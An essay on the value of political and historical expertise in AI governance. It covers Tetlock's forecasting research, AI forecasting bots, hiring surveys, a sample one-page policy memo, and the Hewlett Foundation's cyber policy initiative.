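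According to Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, specialists had trouble forecasting better than generalists, and had trouble beating past frequencies on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. That is a poor result for people paid for their expertise, though Tetlock and colleagues complain that reviewers exaggerated how badly the experts did. Popular accounts often say that the average expert did little better than random guessing.

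### How to score a forecast

Tetlock's later studies mostly use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an 80% chance to an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
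|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |

The score penalizes overconfidence heavily. Suppose an expert gives an 80% chance to each of 100 events. If 80 of them happen, the average score is 0.16. If only 65 happen, it worsens to 0.25, which someone who knew nothing would get by saying 50% every time. The expert still knew that the events were more likely than not, and would have scored 0.23 by saying 65%. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton), Tetlock says the book's major finding is that experts are "pretty seriously overconfident". So some of their poor record may come from how they turned knowledge into numbers, rather than from a lack of knowledge.

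A forecaster also needs to tell likely events from unlikely ones, which researchers call discrimination. If 5% of bills become law, someone who gives every bill a 5% chance is perfectly calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as forecast. But those forecasts don't help a lobbyist decide which bill to work on.

### One big idea or many

The experts' style of thinking did predict their accuracy. Tetlock used a questionnaire to place them on a scale between "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many smaller ones and distrust grand theories. The names come from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range questions in their own field, where they knew enough to explain away doubts.

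Foxes also changed their minds more when events surprised them. Suppose an expert is 80% sure that hardliners control a government, and says in advance that a certain reform has a 20% chance of passing if hardliners are in control and an 80% chance if they aren't. If the reform passes, the rules of probability require the expert's confidence to fall from 80% to 50%. Tetlock found that surprised foxes made about 59% of the required change and surprised hedgehogs about 19%, according to Collins's figures. In this example, a fox would end up about 62% sure that hardliners were in control, and a hedgehog about 74%.

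An AI policy analyst who traces every government decision to one big idea, such as company lobbying or the race with China, will sometimes be brilliantly right, but will probably be wrong more often than a colleague who weighs several explanations. Foxes, who draw on many ideas, were more accurate than hedgehogs, who rely on one, but they were still less accurate than the more sophisticated statistical models.

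### Skilled amateurs, and where specialists did better

In 1961 an American officer named David Gray helped assess a plan to land exiles in Cuba and wrote that it had a "fair chance" of success. He meant that the odds were not too good, but President Kennedy apparently took the phrase more hopefully, and the landing at the Bay of Pigs failed. *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments* uses this story to argue for stating probabilities as numbers. It also describes how the research wing of the American intelligence services paid for forecasting tournaments from 2011 to 2015.

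Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran the winning team, which recruited thousands of volunteers and asked them to forecast events such as elections and wars. Mellers and colleagues (2014) found that training in probability, working in teams and grouping the best forecasters together all improved accuracy. The top 2% each year, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, included many people with no background in world politics.

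Comparing the superforecasters directly with the experts in Tetlock's 2005 book would be unfair, because his team picked the superforecasters out of thousands for their accuracy, while the experts were in the study because of their jobs. The tournaments show that testing people is a better way to find good forecasters than reading their CVs, but they leave open how much knowing the subject would help an equally talented forecaster.

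Tetlock and colleagues' 2023 study comes closer to an answer. In 1988 and 1997, alongside his main project, Tetlock had asked small groups which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. He also asked the 1997 group which borders would change. By 2022 the outcomes of all the questions were known.

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the next 25 years | 42 | 40 |
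| Questions where the change happened | 5 | 9 |
| Specialists' average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters' average Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |

Good (low) scores were easy to get on the nuclear questions because most countries never tested a bomb. Someone who always predicted no change would have scored 0.12 over 25 years. The specialists did much better than that, and even beat a rule that used hindsight about how often such changes occur, but they had no advantage on the border questions.

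The samples were small, though. Only 4 of 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of 34 in 1997 were nuclear specialists, and the five changes all came from India, Pakistan and North Korea. Forecasters gave quick answers in steps of ten percentage points, so they had to round a 3% chance down to zero. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock and the same co-authors say their study undercuts the generalisation that specialists struggle to beat well-informed generalists. The study does weaken that generalisation, but evidence from three countries can't overturn the earlier result.

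A plausible explanation is that a bomb programme takes many years, and specialists can follow reactors, enrichment plants and official policy as it develops. Borders often move because of a war or a collapsing state, which can happen quickly. If the same pattern holds for AI, specialists should be better at predicting which countries will be able to train the most advanced models in ten years than which parliament will pass an AI law next spring, because training those models depends on visible things such as chips and power stations.

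Specialists may also exaggerate the dangers in their own subject, since the dangers make their work important. The nuclear specialists overestimated how far the bomb would spread, but by less than the others did. American political scientists have done worse on threats to democracy. Little's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* compares predictions about 82 events, most of them bad for democracy, with what happened. Bright Line Watch, which runs these surveys, now adjusts its experts' forecasts because they have tended to be too gloomy (*A Partial Democratic Rebound?*, 2026). People who campaign for AI safety could easily have the same bias.

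Professional analysts in at least one intelligence unit have a better record than Tetlock's experts. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored more than 1,500 forecasts that a Canadian unit had made over about six years, and found high calibration and discrimination. But the analysts chose what to forecast and could avoid questions they had no idea about, while Tetlock's experts had to answer whatever he asked.

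Knowing the subject helped a little with one question about AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to predict risks such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well overall on the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. But the superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. The superforecasters favoured predicting from past frequencies, which are a poor guide when a technology is changing fast.

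### Bots that forecast as well as professionals

In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). Another AI came second. The forecasting website Metaculus runs the Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines. It also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the gap between the two teams over two years.

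| Period | Professionals' lead (points per question) |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | 8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.3 |

The summer lead was so small that luck could easily explain it. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the best ten, so a buyer has to choose carefully. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion in July from a separate test.

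Some forecasters quickly changed their minds about AI. Robert de Neufville wrote that it could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he described AI forecasters as close to human performance. He works with a company that sells AI forecasts, so he has some interest in making this claim, but the scores support it.

Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, as Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. An AI policy group that wants to know how likely a Senate vote is by June can now get a good estimate from an AI system for much less, so few organisations will need to hire a political scientist for that.

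It can be hard to decide what counts as an answer to a forecasting question. Bright Line Watch asked forecasters whether a senior American military leader would join an election campaign in 2025 or 2026. Human forecasters on Metaculus gave this a 7% chance. Two AI forecasters put it at 99% or more because they had found that a former head of the Navy Reserve had already filed to run for Congress. They were right, and Metaculus closed the question. But one of the same systems gave a 98% chance that a state would lose its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics, while the human forecasters gave 3%. Bright Line Watch judged that the system's evidence wasn't enough to settle the question. A lawyer who knew such laws could have helped with that question.

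Specialists may also know things that nobody has published. A bot could not have learned from the news in June 2025 that Marsha Blackburn was about to abandon the deal on state AI laws, but someone in her office might have known. That person could give the bot this information, but the value would then come from the private information.

Advisers usually need conditional forecasts, which are forecasts of what will happen if someone takes a particular action. Alexander lists these among the open problems for AI forecasters. They are hard to score because only one version of events takes place. They can also mislead. Suppose companies endorse 20 of 100 similar bills and 12 of those pass, while only 8 of the other 80 do. An endorsed bill has a 60% chance of passing, compared with 10% for the rest, but the endorsement may add very little if companies prefer to endorse bills that are already likely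 to pass. A political scientist knows to look for this problem, though a good AI system may soon be just as careful.

### Advice that isn't a forecast

Much political advice is like the work of a lawyer drafting a contract, who finds the clause the parties would fight over and rewrites it. Clients don't choose that lawyer by asking for the exact probability that the parties will end up in court. Similarly, someone who reads a safety-testing bill and asks who has to agree before the first test can begin has improved it, even if they have no idea whether it will pass. Someone who notices that *anquan* in a Chinese proposal can mean either "safety" or "security" has also helped without making a forecast.

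This reply to Tetlock is good up to a point, but advice usually contains a forecast. Someone who recommends moving a testing office out of the Commerce Department is predicting that the department would favour industry. If specialists are overconfident about elections and wars, they are probably overconfident about this too, and they rarely find out whether they were right, because nobody tries both arrangements. The reply also doesn't guarantee specialists a job. AI systems can read bills and spot vague phrases too, so employers will have to compare their comments with a specialist's.

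### Whether officials use research

Good advice also has to reach policymakers. In *What Do Policymakers Want From Us?* (2014), the political scientists Paul Avey and Michael Desch surveyed current and former senior American national security officials. About a quarter of those they approached replied, 234 in all. Most respondents followed academic work on their subject. They liked studies of particular regions and case studies, historical or recent, but found formal models and heavy statistics much less useful.

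Those preferences favour historians and regional specialists over many of the political scientists whom leading departments now train. They also suggest that White House officials may not welcome a briefing based on the stag hunt. But officials who dislike academics were probably less likely to reply to the survey, and respondents may have counted reading a professor's newspaper article as using research. Avey, Desch and four co-authors extended the survey to trade and development officials in 2022, but still relied on officials' descriptions of their own habits.

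The sociologist Carol Weiss argued in the 1970s that surveys looking for direct use will miss most of what research does, because officials seldom read a study and then make the decision it recommends. Ideas reach them slowly through colleagues, journalists and their own education, and change what they think the problem is and which solutions seem reasonable. Weiss called this "enlightenment". She and Michael Bucuvalas later asked 155 mental health officials to judge summaries of real studies. The officials valued sound research that gave them something practical to do, but also research that challenged existing policy, which could be useful long before anyone was ready to act on it.

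Avey and Desch doubt that technical research reaches senior officials indirectly as often as scholars like to think. Their survey can't settle the question, because an official who got an idea from a newspaper may not know that it came from a journal. Weiss's argument is hard to refute for the same reason, and academics whose work seems to go unread have an interest in believing it.

Research can sometimes change a decision directly. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), the economist Jonas Hjort and colleagues invited randomly chosen Brazilian mayors to a short session on evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Attending the session raised the chance that a mayor's town adopted the letters by about ten percentage points. A mayor can send letters without asking many people, but several people or institutions can block a federal AI law, so research on it is more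 likely to matter in the way Weiss described, by shaping what many people believe before the bill arrives.

Bad ideas spread in the same way, a process Weiss called "endarkenment". An American official in the 1980s didn't need to read a study to absorb the mistaken belief that Japan would overtake the United States. A scholar who persuades Washington to see AI as a race, or as a new atomic bomb, may have more influence than any forecaster, but nobody will measure that scholar's accuracy with a Brier score, as they do for forecasters.

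## Which skills do employers look for, and which do scholars lack?

Employers in AI governance who have described their needs mostly want skills that are harder to score than a forecasting record. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about whom they wanted to hire and what applicants lacked. For governance jobs, they said applicants most lacked knowledge of policy combined with direct experience of government. Many technically strong applicants didn't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or how officials actually make policy.

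That complaint covers a shortage of basic knowledge about government and a shortage of practical political skill. A decent undergraduate course in American politics teaches the basics, such as which agencies exist and what Congress does. But employers also wanted people who could judge political timing, get a decision through a bureaucracy and build relationships across party lines, and they thought nobody could learn this from reading alone. In their experience, the applicants who succeeded could stay on good terms with people who disagreed with them, compromise and put up with frustrating procedures, while others struggled despite being very good analysts. These employers could therefore find the knowledge in politics graduates and the practical skills in former congressional staffers.

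The evidence is thin, though. Most of the 23 interviews were about technical jobs, and Teichman doesn't say how many covered governance. Employers' complaints also depend on who applies. Those who recruit from engineers will complain that applicants don't understand Congress, while a foreign ministry full of politics graduates might complain that nobody can read a technical report. MATS also has an interest in one of its own recommendations, which is to place more people in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks, because it promotes itself partly on placing people. Still, it is hard to see how else anyone would get the experience.

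An earlier, smaller set of interviews, in 2023, covered research organisations, think tanks and AI companies. All of them wanted people for policy development and found them scarce, because few people can both judge whether a policy would do good overall and work out exactly what an official would have to do to carry it out. Employers valued people who knew how an institution worked on paper, how it worked in practice, and what to ask to find the difference.

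Some of the 2023 advice should encourage historians. Several employers thought junior researchers knew too few facts, such as how the United States had regulated cybersecurity, and were too comfortable with abstractions. They also thought juniors spent too long learning who was doing what in AI governance, which anyone can pick up quickly. Weak writing held some applicants back. Later interviewees agreed that practical knowledge of government and clear communication are in short supply, but they said much less about the value of knowing past cases, so the evidence for that still comes from a few conversations in 2023.

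### What job advertisements ask for

80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, runs a job board for roles it thinks could reduce the largest risks from AI and other sources. It reported in *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) that demand for policy skills rose after mid-2023 and stayed high through 2024, which fits the interviews. But the charity had just moved AI governance to the top of its career rankings, so its staff may simply have been looking harder for such jobs.

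*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) is a larger analysis of the same board that separates employers by type. It uses the skill labels that 80,000 Hours attached to each advertisement from March 2023 to March 2026, and an advertisement can have several labels. More than half of the advertisements from public bodies came from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. Without the institute's advertisements, the mix of skill labels for public bodies is very different.

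| Employer | Advertisements | Policy | Research | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All employers | 3,654 | 24% | 43% | 21% |
| AI Security Institute | 215 | 39% | 54% | 33% |
| Other public bodies | 171 | 75% | 40% | 12% |
| Large AI companies | 645 | 14% | 37% | 39% |

Three-quarters of the advertisements from other public bodies asked for policy skills, compared with about one in seven from the AI companies, where information security was the most common requirement. Among 349 leadership posts at all kinds of employer, 34% asked for policy skills and only 3% for software engineering. Zurek warns against reading too much into this, because the labels record only the most important skills and many leaders will need some technical knowledge.

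Nearly half of the policy advertisements (414 of 890) also asked for research skills, which is good news for people with doctorates. Zurek lists eight common combinations of skills, the least frequent of which occurred 104 times, and policy with software engineering is not among them. Employers seem to advertise for these two skills separately more often than together, although many people in the field talk about wanting someone who can both code and draft a bill.

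The figures don't show who got the jobs, and "policy" could describe a lawyer, an economist or a former staffer. They cover only the posts that 80,000 Hours chooses to list, and organisations often fill senior posts without advertising. 80,000 Hours says employers frequently tell it that they would love to hire people with decades of experience, although its board lists few such jobs.

Companies' compliance departments, which advertise far more jobs than this, want a different mixture of skills. Wiese and colleagues scored each skill by dividing its frequency in AI governance job advertisements by its frequency in all job advertisements. Communication, leadership, management and regulatory knowledge all scored highly, and technical and research skills mattered less than in jobs labelled AI ethics. *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?* (2026) examined 1,143 American privacy jobs, 51% of which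 mentioned AI, and similarly found that employers often wanted technical, legal and interpersonal skills from the same person. A political scientist could do some of these jobs, but would be competing with lawyers and privacy managers who have already done them.

### What a degree supplies

The career guides from 80,000 Hours list different requirements for research and government work. *AI policy and strategy research* calls previous research experience the most important qualification. Political and bureaucratic skills matter less for researchers who deal mainly with other researchers. *AI policy in the US government* asks for a working knowledge of AI, an understanding of which institutions do what, and the ability to build trust. It says that policy master's degrees, law degrees and relevant doctorates help, especially for senior jobs, but that a job in industry or technical research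 often helps more than a general policy background.

80,000 Hours bases this guidance mostly on conversations with people in the field and doesn't measure how well applicants with each background do. The guidance matches the interviews on practical skills, but both may draw on the same small group of employers and advisers.

The table sorts the main skills by how much someone with a degree in politics or history would have to learn to use them in AI policy.

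| | Skill | What is different in policy work |
|---|---|---|
| Carries over | Weighing evidence | The deadline may be tonight |
| Carries over | Knowledge of past cases | An official wants the closest two, with the main differences |
| Carries over | Languages | A Chinese speaker also needs the technical vocabulary |
| Carries over | How institutions work on paper | Departments reorganise, so the knowledge needs updating |
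| Needs adapting | Writing | The conclusion comes first and the method mostly disappears |
| Needs adapting | Choosing a question | It matters whether someone has to decide soon, and much less whether the question is new |
| Needs adapting | Statistics and game theory | The reader needs the result in ordinary words |
| Learned on the job | Briefing | A minister interrupts, asks about something else and leaves after ten minutes |
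| Learned on the job | Timing | An office that ignores a proposal in March may need one in June |
| Learned on the job | Relationships across parties | People on both sides have to believe that a promise will hold |
| Learned on the job | Accepting partial wins | Someone has to choose which half of the proposal to give up |

Academic life can make the last skill harder to learn. Scholars build their reputations by defending original arguments against critics, but for a staffer, getting two of five clauses into a bill under another office's name is a success. The first group of skills is easy to undervalue because people who have them tend to forget that others don't. Among MATS's technically strong applicants, someone who knew how a regulation comes about would have stood out.

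Policy work requires knowledge of the subject as well as of institutions. Congress passed major laws on the opioid epidemic in 2016 and 2018, but deaths kept rising until 2022. 80,000 Hours explains that the laws dealt mainly with prescriptions, while illegally made fentanyl was causing the increase. Anyone who writes rules for AI also risks writing sound rules for an outdated problem.

### Turning a chapter into a one-page memo

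People with doctorates often arrive in government with "few skills for doing the actual work of government", according to the editor's introduction to *A Gap in the Bridge* (2026), by Potter, Allen and Taussig. All three have doctorates, and they wrote the essay as a guide to public service for researchers in international affairs. They credit existing programmes with teaching scholars to give briefings, write opinion articles and choose research questions that matter to policy. Those skills help a professor to advise officials, but an official also has to get papers approved by several other offices on short deadlines.

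Doctoral programmes typically do not train or encourage students to write for policymakers, as an older article in War on the Rocks noted. The article also lists academics who became national security adviser, including Henry Kissinger, Zbigniew Brzezinski and Condoleezza Rice. They show that a scholar can learn the work, but presidents picked them from thousands of candidates, so they are a poor guide to how an ordinary new graduate will do.

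Employers may be partly at fault too. In *Bridging the Gap to Nowhere?*, Spokojny suggests that foreign-policy officials may not know how to use scholarship. He has been an American diplomat and a congressional staffer, and was working on a doctorate in political science. If he is right, a department that hires one good scholar and changes nothing else will probably waste the appointment.

An invented example shows how much has to change. A historian has written a 12,000-word chapter on how the United States and the Soviet Union came to warn each other about missile tests. It starts with ten pages on earlier scholarship, follows the negotiations from 1971 to 1988, and argues that exchanging routine notices made officials on both sides more willing to accept inspections later. An American diplomat preparing for the AI dialogue with China has five minutes to read about it. The historian might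 send this:

> To: Deputy head of delegation, AI dialogue
>
> We need a decision by Friday on whether to propose that the United States and China notify each other before starting a very large AI training run. I recommend proposing this as a voluntary one-year trial. In 1988 Washington and Moscow agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, which made either less likely to mistake a test for an attack and required no inspectors. China signed a similar agreement with Russia in 2009. Satellites and radar can detect a missile launch, but we can't reliably tell from outside what a data centre is doing, so China could skip a notice without our knowing. The trial would make communication routine, but it wouldn't prove that anyone was holding back. We could instead wait for better ways to check, which may take years, or propose notices only after a serious incident, when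 trust will be lower. Commerce, Defense and the White House must agree, and so must the companies, because no federal rule makes them tell us about training runs in advance. The likely objection is that notices could help China choose targets for spying. Giving only the month and a rough size would reduce this risk. I would reconsider this advice if we had intelligence that China plans to use the notices that way.

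The page leaves out the chapter's main argument, which is about the effects of notices over twenty years. It may be the historian's best idea, but it would take up half the page, and the diplomat isn't deciding about inspections. The footnotes are also left out, though the historian should keep them to hand in case someone asks how the 1988 agreement worked.

The historian could write the paragraph giving the reason without help, and few other people in the building would know about the 2009 agreement. The historian would need an engineer's help with the paragraph on the main difference. *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) reported that there was no method to verify whether someone was training a large model, and the historian would have to ask whether that was still true. The list of who must agree requires help from somebody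 who has recently worked in the government, who might add that one of the three departments will object to anything another proposes.

Many scholars would find the recommendation the hardest part to write. One agreement from the Cold War and one between China and Russia are weak evidence about AI, and a careful historian would want to explain that at length. But the diplomat still has to decide what, if anything, to propose on Friday. The memo therefore names the difference most likely to matter and the fact that would change the advice, which is roughly what Neustadt and May taught.

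### Are engineers or political experts scarcer?

Reuel and colleagues argue that governments lack technical experts. They compared laws and policies from the European Union, the United States and China with what researchers could do, and found rules that relied on tools nobody had built. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires developers to test their most powerful models in standard ways, but no good test existed for many risks. Reuel and colleagues want technical experts to help choose priorities, turn them into precise requirements, and check that companies comply.

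Reuel and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning. Engineers at the American aviation regulator didn't fully understand the software later implicated in two crashes, so they classified it as low-risk and examined it less closely. The case supports hiring people who understand the technology in detail. But the regulator already employed engineers, and Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that limited resources and industry pressure also played a part. More engineers wouldn't necessarily have resisted that pressure.

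A well-known figure is that fewer than 1% of people with new AI doctorates in the United States went into government. The survey behind it was published in 2017, long before most of today's AI agencies existed, and did not measure how many governments needed. *The case for taking your technical expertise to the field of AI policy*, published by 80,000 Hours for job-seekers, reports that people in Washington consider even a bachelor's degree in computer science highly sought after. If they are right, governments were short of fairly basic technical skills and could have reduced the shortage without hiring the world's best researchers.

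Recent evidence from Europe points the same way. When the EU gained new powers over advanced models in August 2026, the unit that evaluates those models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. By October, critics were complaining about the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). A few dozen people is very few to oversee companies around the world. But staff counts don't show which skills are missing, and a team that small could easily be short of lawyers as well as engineers.

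On the other side, Mittelsteadt (2023) complains in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy* that the American government kept giving AI policy to technologists. Only four of the 26 members of the White House's advisory committee on AI had non-technical backgrounds. Congress also ordered that technical experts lead a task force on giving more researchers access to computing power. The task force's 104-page report included detailed plans for running the service, but only two paragraphs on the problem the service was supposed to solve. Mittelsteadt, who is a computer scientist, thinks an economist would have started by asking whether a lack of computing power really kept people out of AI research. He doubts that it did in most cases. His doubt looks much less convincing for the most advanced models, but the task force should have examined the question.

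In *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, a 2024 paper for the research institute Data & Society, Oduro and Kneese argue that governments should hire people from the humanities and social sciences without also requiring technical skills. They describe two self-driving car crashes in which the cars had suitable safety features that the human operators seldom used or hesitated to use. An engineer who tested only the car could have missed the danger. They say they don't mean to devalue technical work.

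Their argument supports recruiting anthropologists and sociologists more than it supports recruiting most political scientists. Someone who studies how drivers behave in a half-automated car may know nothing about getting a bill through the Senate, and the reverse is just as likely. "Social science" covers both kinds of expertise, so a government could follow this advice and still have nobody who understood Congress.

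The newest evidence of deference is Leach's (2026) *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, which examines six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Leach argues that they shaped what senators thought AI was and which kinds of regulation seemed possible.

That finding is compatible with a shortage of engineers in government. A chief executive who testifies to the Senate may be a technologist, but is there to represent a company. Mittelsteadt's count puts Silicon Valley executives and academic computer scientists in the same group, although their interests differ. A committee with no engineers has to rely on those the companies send, so hiring its own could reduce its deference to industry. Reuel and colleagues make a related point about technical standards,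 which industry mostly writes and regulators then use.

Geoff Mulgan, who used to run the British prime minister's strategy unit, calls politicians negligent in *Not so Intelligent About Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for Global Brief, and says scientists were as badly prepared to design institutions as legislators would be to program algorithms. His example is the 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to pause training for six months. It had popular support but no serious plan for making companies stop, and none did. A political scientist would have asked who could order the pause and how they would enforce it.

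No one has directly measured which kind of expert is scarcer. Job advertisements show which skills employers want, but not how hard those skills are to find. An organisation might fill ten advertised policy jobs within a week while one security job stays open for a year. The number of qualified applicants for each post, which employers already know, would settle much of the dispute. Governments also need people who are neither kind of expert. Participants in a discussion reported in CSET's *Government as an Employer of AI Talent* quickly agreed that government needed programme managers, strategists and policy analysts who understood AI, as well as technical staff.

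For now, which skills are hardest to find depends on the employer. An institute that tests models probably has more trouble finding engineers, because AI companies want the same people and pay much more. Groups that lobby for safety rules are more likely to lack political experience, as Green-Lowe's count suggested. Neither case shows a shortage of people with political science or history degrees. The employers in the MATS interviews did have trouble finding people with the basic knowledge that such degrees provide, but most of what they struggled to find comes from working in government.

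AI may change which skills employers look for. Employers told MATS Research in 2025 that within two to five years they expected to need fewer junior technical staff and more people with judgement and skill at dealing with others. They were thinking mainly of AI systems that write code, which have improved a great deal since. The same systems can also summarise a literature or draft the memo above, so the trend may not favour junior policy researchers. But senators will probably still want to hear from people they have known for years.

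### How much AI, and how much politics

80,000 Hours says people in government need to know enough about AI to engage with it seriously, but don't need to be leading researchers. That is sensible but vague, and it would be better to define "enough" by what they would have to notice in an ordinary week at work.

Several laws apply only to models that take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. A chip that can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and runs at 40% of that speed in practice, would need 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 2.9 million days. A company could finish in 100 days with about 29,000 such chips. Anyone who can follow this calculation can see why an inspector might look for very large data centres. They can also see how the rule becomes outdated as chips improve, because with chips four times as fast the company would need only about 7,200.

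A congressional staffer needs to know that the threshold counts the computing power used in training, and that a model can also do better after release when it uses more computing power on each question. Someone who misses this could write a law that doesn't cover an important source of new abilities. The staffer doesn't need to know how to program those chips. A few weeks of study and a patient engineer to call would probably be enough.

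Engineers need a similar minimum knowledge of politics. One proposed way to check on AI development is to build chips that report how they are being used. In 2025 American lawmakers proposed making exported chips report their location, which would help to catch smugglers. That July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chips it sold in China had hidden back doors. Nvidia said they had none. An engineer could design a perfectly secure reporting chip that Chinese buyers still refuse to buy because they see it as an American spying device. An engineer who consulted a China specialist early on might design a chip that both governments could inspect.

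How much of each a person needs varies with the job.

| Job | Enough AI | Enough politics |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional staffer | What training and testing involve, and what a threshold misses | Which members could block the bill, and what they want |
| Treaty researcher or diplomat | What outsiders can observe, and how easily people can copy a finished model | The other government's institutions, and ideally its language |
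| Rule-writer at a regulator | How to question a company's test results, with an engineer's help | What the law allows and what a court might strike down |
| Lobbyist for a safety group | How to explain the risk in two minutes without exaggerating | Who else has visited the office, and what they asked for |
| Engineer who tests models | Full professional skill | Which decision depends on the result, and who will challenge it |

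The guide *The US AI policy landscape* draws similar distinctions between workplaces. Congress and the White House suit people who like fast, social work across many subjects, while federal agencies often reward technical knowledge and patience with bureaucracy. The guide also suggests that people who expect the most important AI decisions within three to five years consider a short master's degree instead of a doctorate. A student who starts a doctorate now would probably finish after those decisions. Someone who already has a doctorate can learn the calculation above in an afternoon.

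## How can AI policy recruit and train people who understand politics?

Besides learning the subject, a historian or congressional staffer who wants to work on AI needs a job to move into and someone to learn from. The Hewlett Foundation, a large Californian charity, spent ten years trying to supply both for cyber policy, which covers government decisions about hacking, encryption, surveillance and privacy. Outside evaluators examined the effort in 2016, 2020 and 2023, so it is the best-documented precedent for doing the same for AI.

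### Ten years of cyber policy

Garcia, Steinbach and Kramer (2014), in *A Proposed Cyber Initiative*, told the foundation's board that hardly anyone was thinking about cybersecurity as a long-term question of public policy. Most of the people they interviewed could name only one or two experts to turn to for ideas, and usually named the same ones. Officials called the subject "cybersecurity", engineers called it "computer security" and companies called it "infosec". Very few people combined political judgement with technical knowledge. Garcia and colleagues asked for $4 million a year for five years to pay for independent research and to bring officials, companies and outside experts together. They expected these people to trust each other more and other funders to follow.

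The Hewlett Foundation soon gave $15 million each to MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, which together was more than twice the original request. Its *Building the cyber policy talent pipeline* describes nearly 60 grants to more than 20 universities. From 2017 the foundation also made larger and longer grants to think tanks, including CSET and the free-market R Street Institute. Its cyber initiative made 344 grants totaling $163.6 million, according to Informing Change's *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023). The foundation's *The Cyber Initiative* reports more than 100 recipients.

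Many people doubted early on that universities should get so much of the money. The Hewlett Foundation's *Evaluation of Network Building* (2016), by the consultancy Camber Collective, draws on more than 30 confidential interviews, about half of them with people the foundation funded. Over half of the interviewees thought academics worked too slowly, chose questions that officials didn't care about, or didn't want to talk to officials. Every former policymaker interviewed doubted the value of most academic work on cyber policy, although only six interviewees came from government policymaking.

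Some much cheaper projects had already produced results. A Harvard centre gathered experts from companies, universities, campaign groups and the intelligence agencies for meetings of seven or eight hours, and they wrote an influential report on encryption called *Don't Panic*. The evaluation gives the project's cost as $380,000 in one place and about $500,000 in another. One academic spent roughly $5,000 to bring a senior official from the Federal Communications Commission to campus. The official heard about ten problems the researchers had picked, then described the ones her own staff were stuck on, and some of the researchers changed what they worked on. The evaluators noted that it would be unfair to compare these projects directly with a university programme that had barely begun to teach, but one $15 million grant could pay for 3,000 visits like the official's.

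A well-known scholar at one of the three universities told the evaluators that no department would give tenure to someone whose work crossed so many subjects, and that they would never advise a student to follow the same path. According to the Hewlett Foundation's summary of the 2020 evaluation of training, universities still gave staff little reward for work across disciplines, and the programmes struggled to win over university leaders and find money. The evaluators also noticed that the foundation had funded no university that mainly serves minority students. The foundation then gave four such universities $5–6 million each in 2022 and 2023, too late for them to benefit from most of the introductions and training that earlier recipients had received.

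By the end, more students were enrolling in and graduating from cyber policy courses, and many of the people Informing Change interviewed were confident that the new university centres would last. But demand for the graduates was still low. The foundation had paid to train people on the assumption that employers would want them, and one expert told the evaluators that helping people "actually get jobs" needed more emphasis. The division between technical and policy experts had narrowed but not closed. Some interviewees thought the large early grants had put off other funders, who may have concluded that their money wasn't needed. That would be the opposite of what Garcia and colleagues had promised the board.

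It is very hard to know how much of the growth would have happened anyway. Edward Snowden had revealed American surveillance programmes the year before the initiative began, and Russian hackers interfered in the 2016 election, so plenty of students would have become interested without a grant. In *Marking the end of the Cyber Initiative*, the Hewlett Foundation concludes that it both created interest and benefited from interest that was growing anyway. That is plausible, but the evidence comes mostly from the foundation's staff, the people it paid and other funders. The foundation also commissioned a comparison of 17 cybersecurity degrees, but this used public information about the programmes, so it was better evidence of what students learned than of where they went to work.

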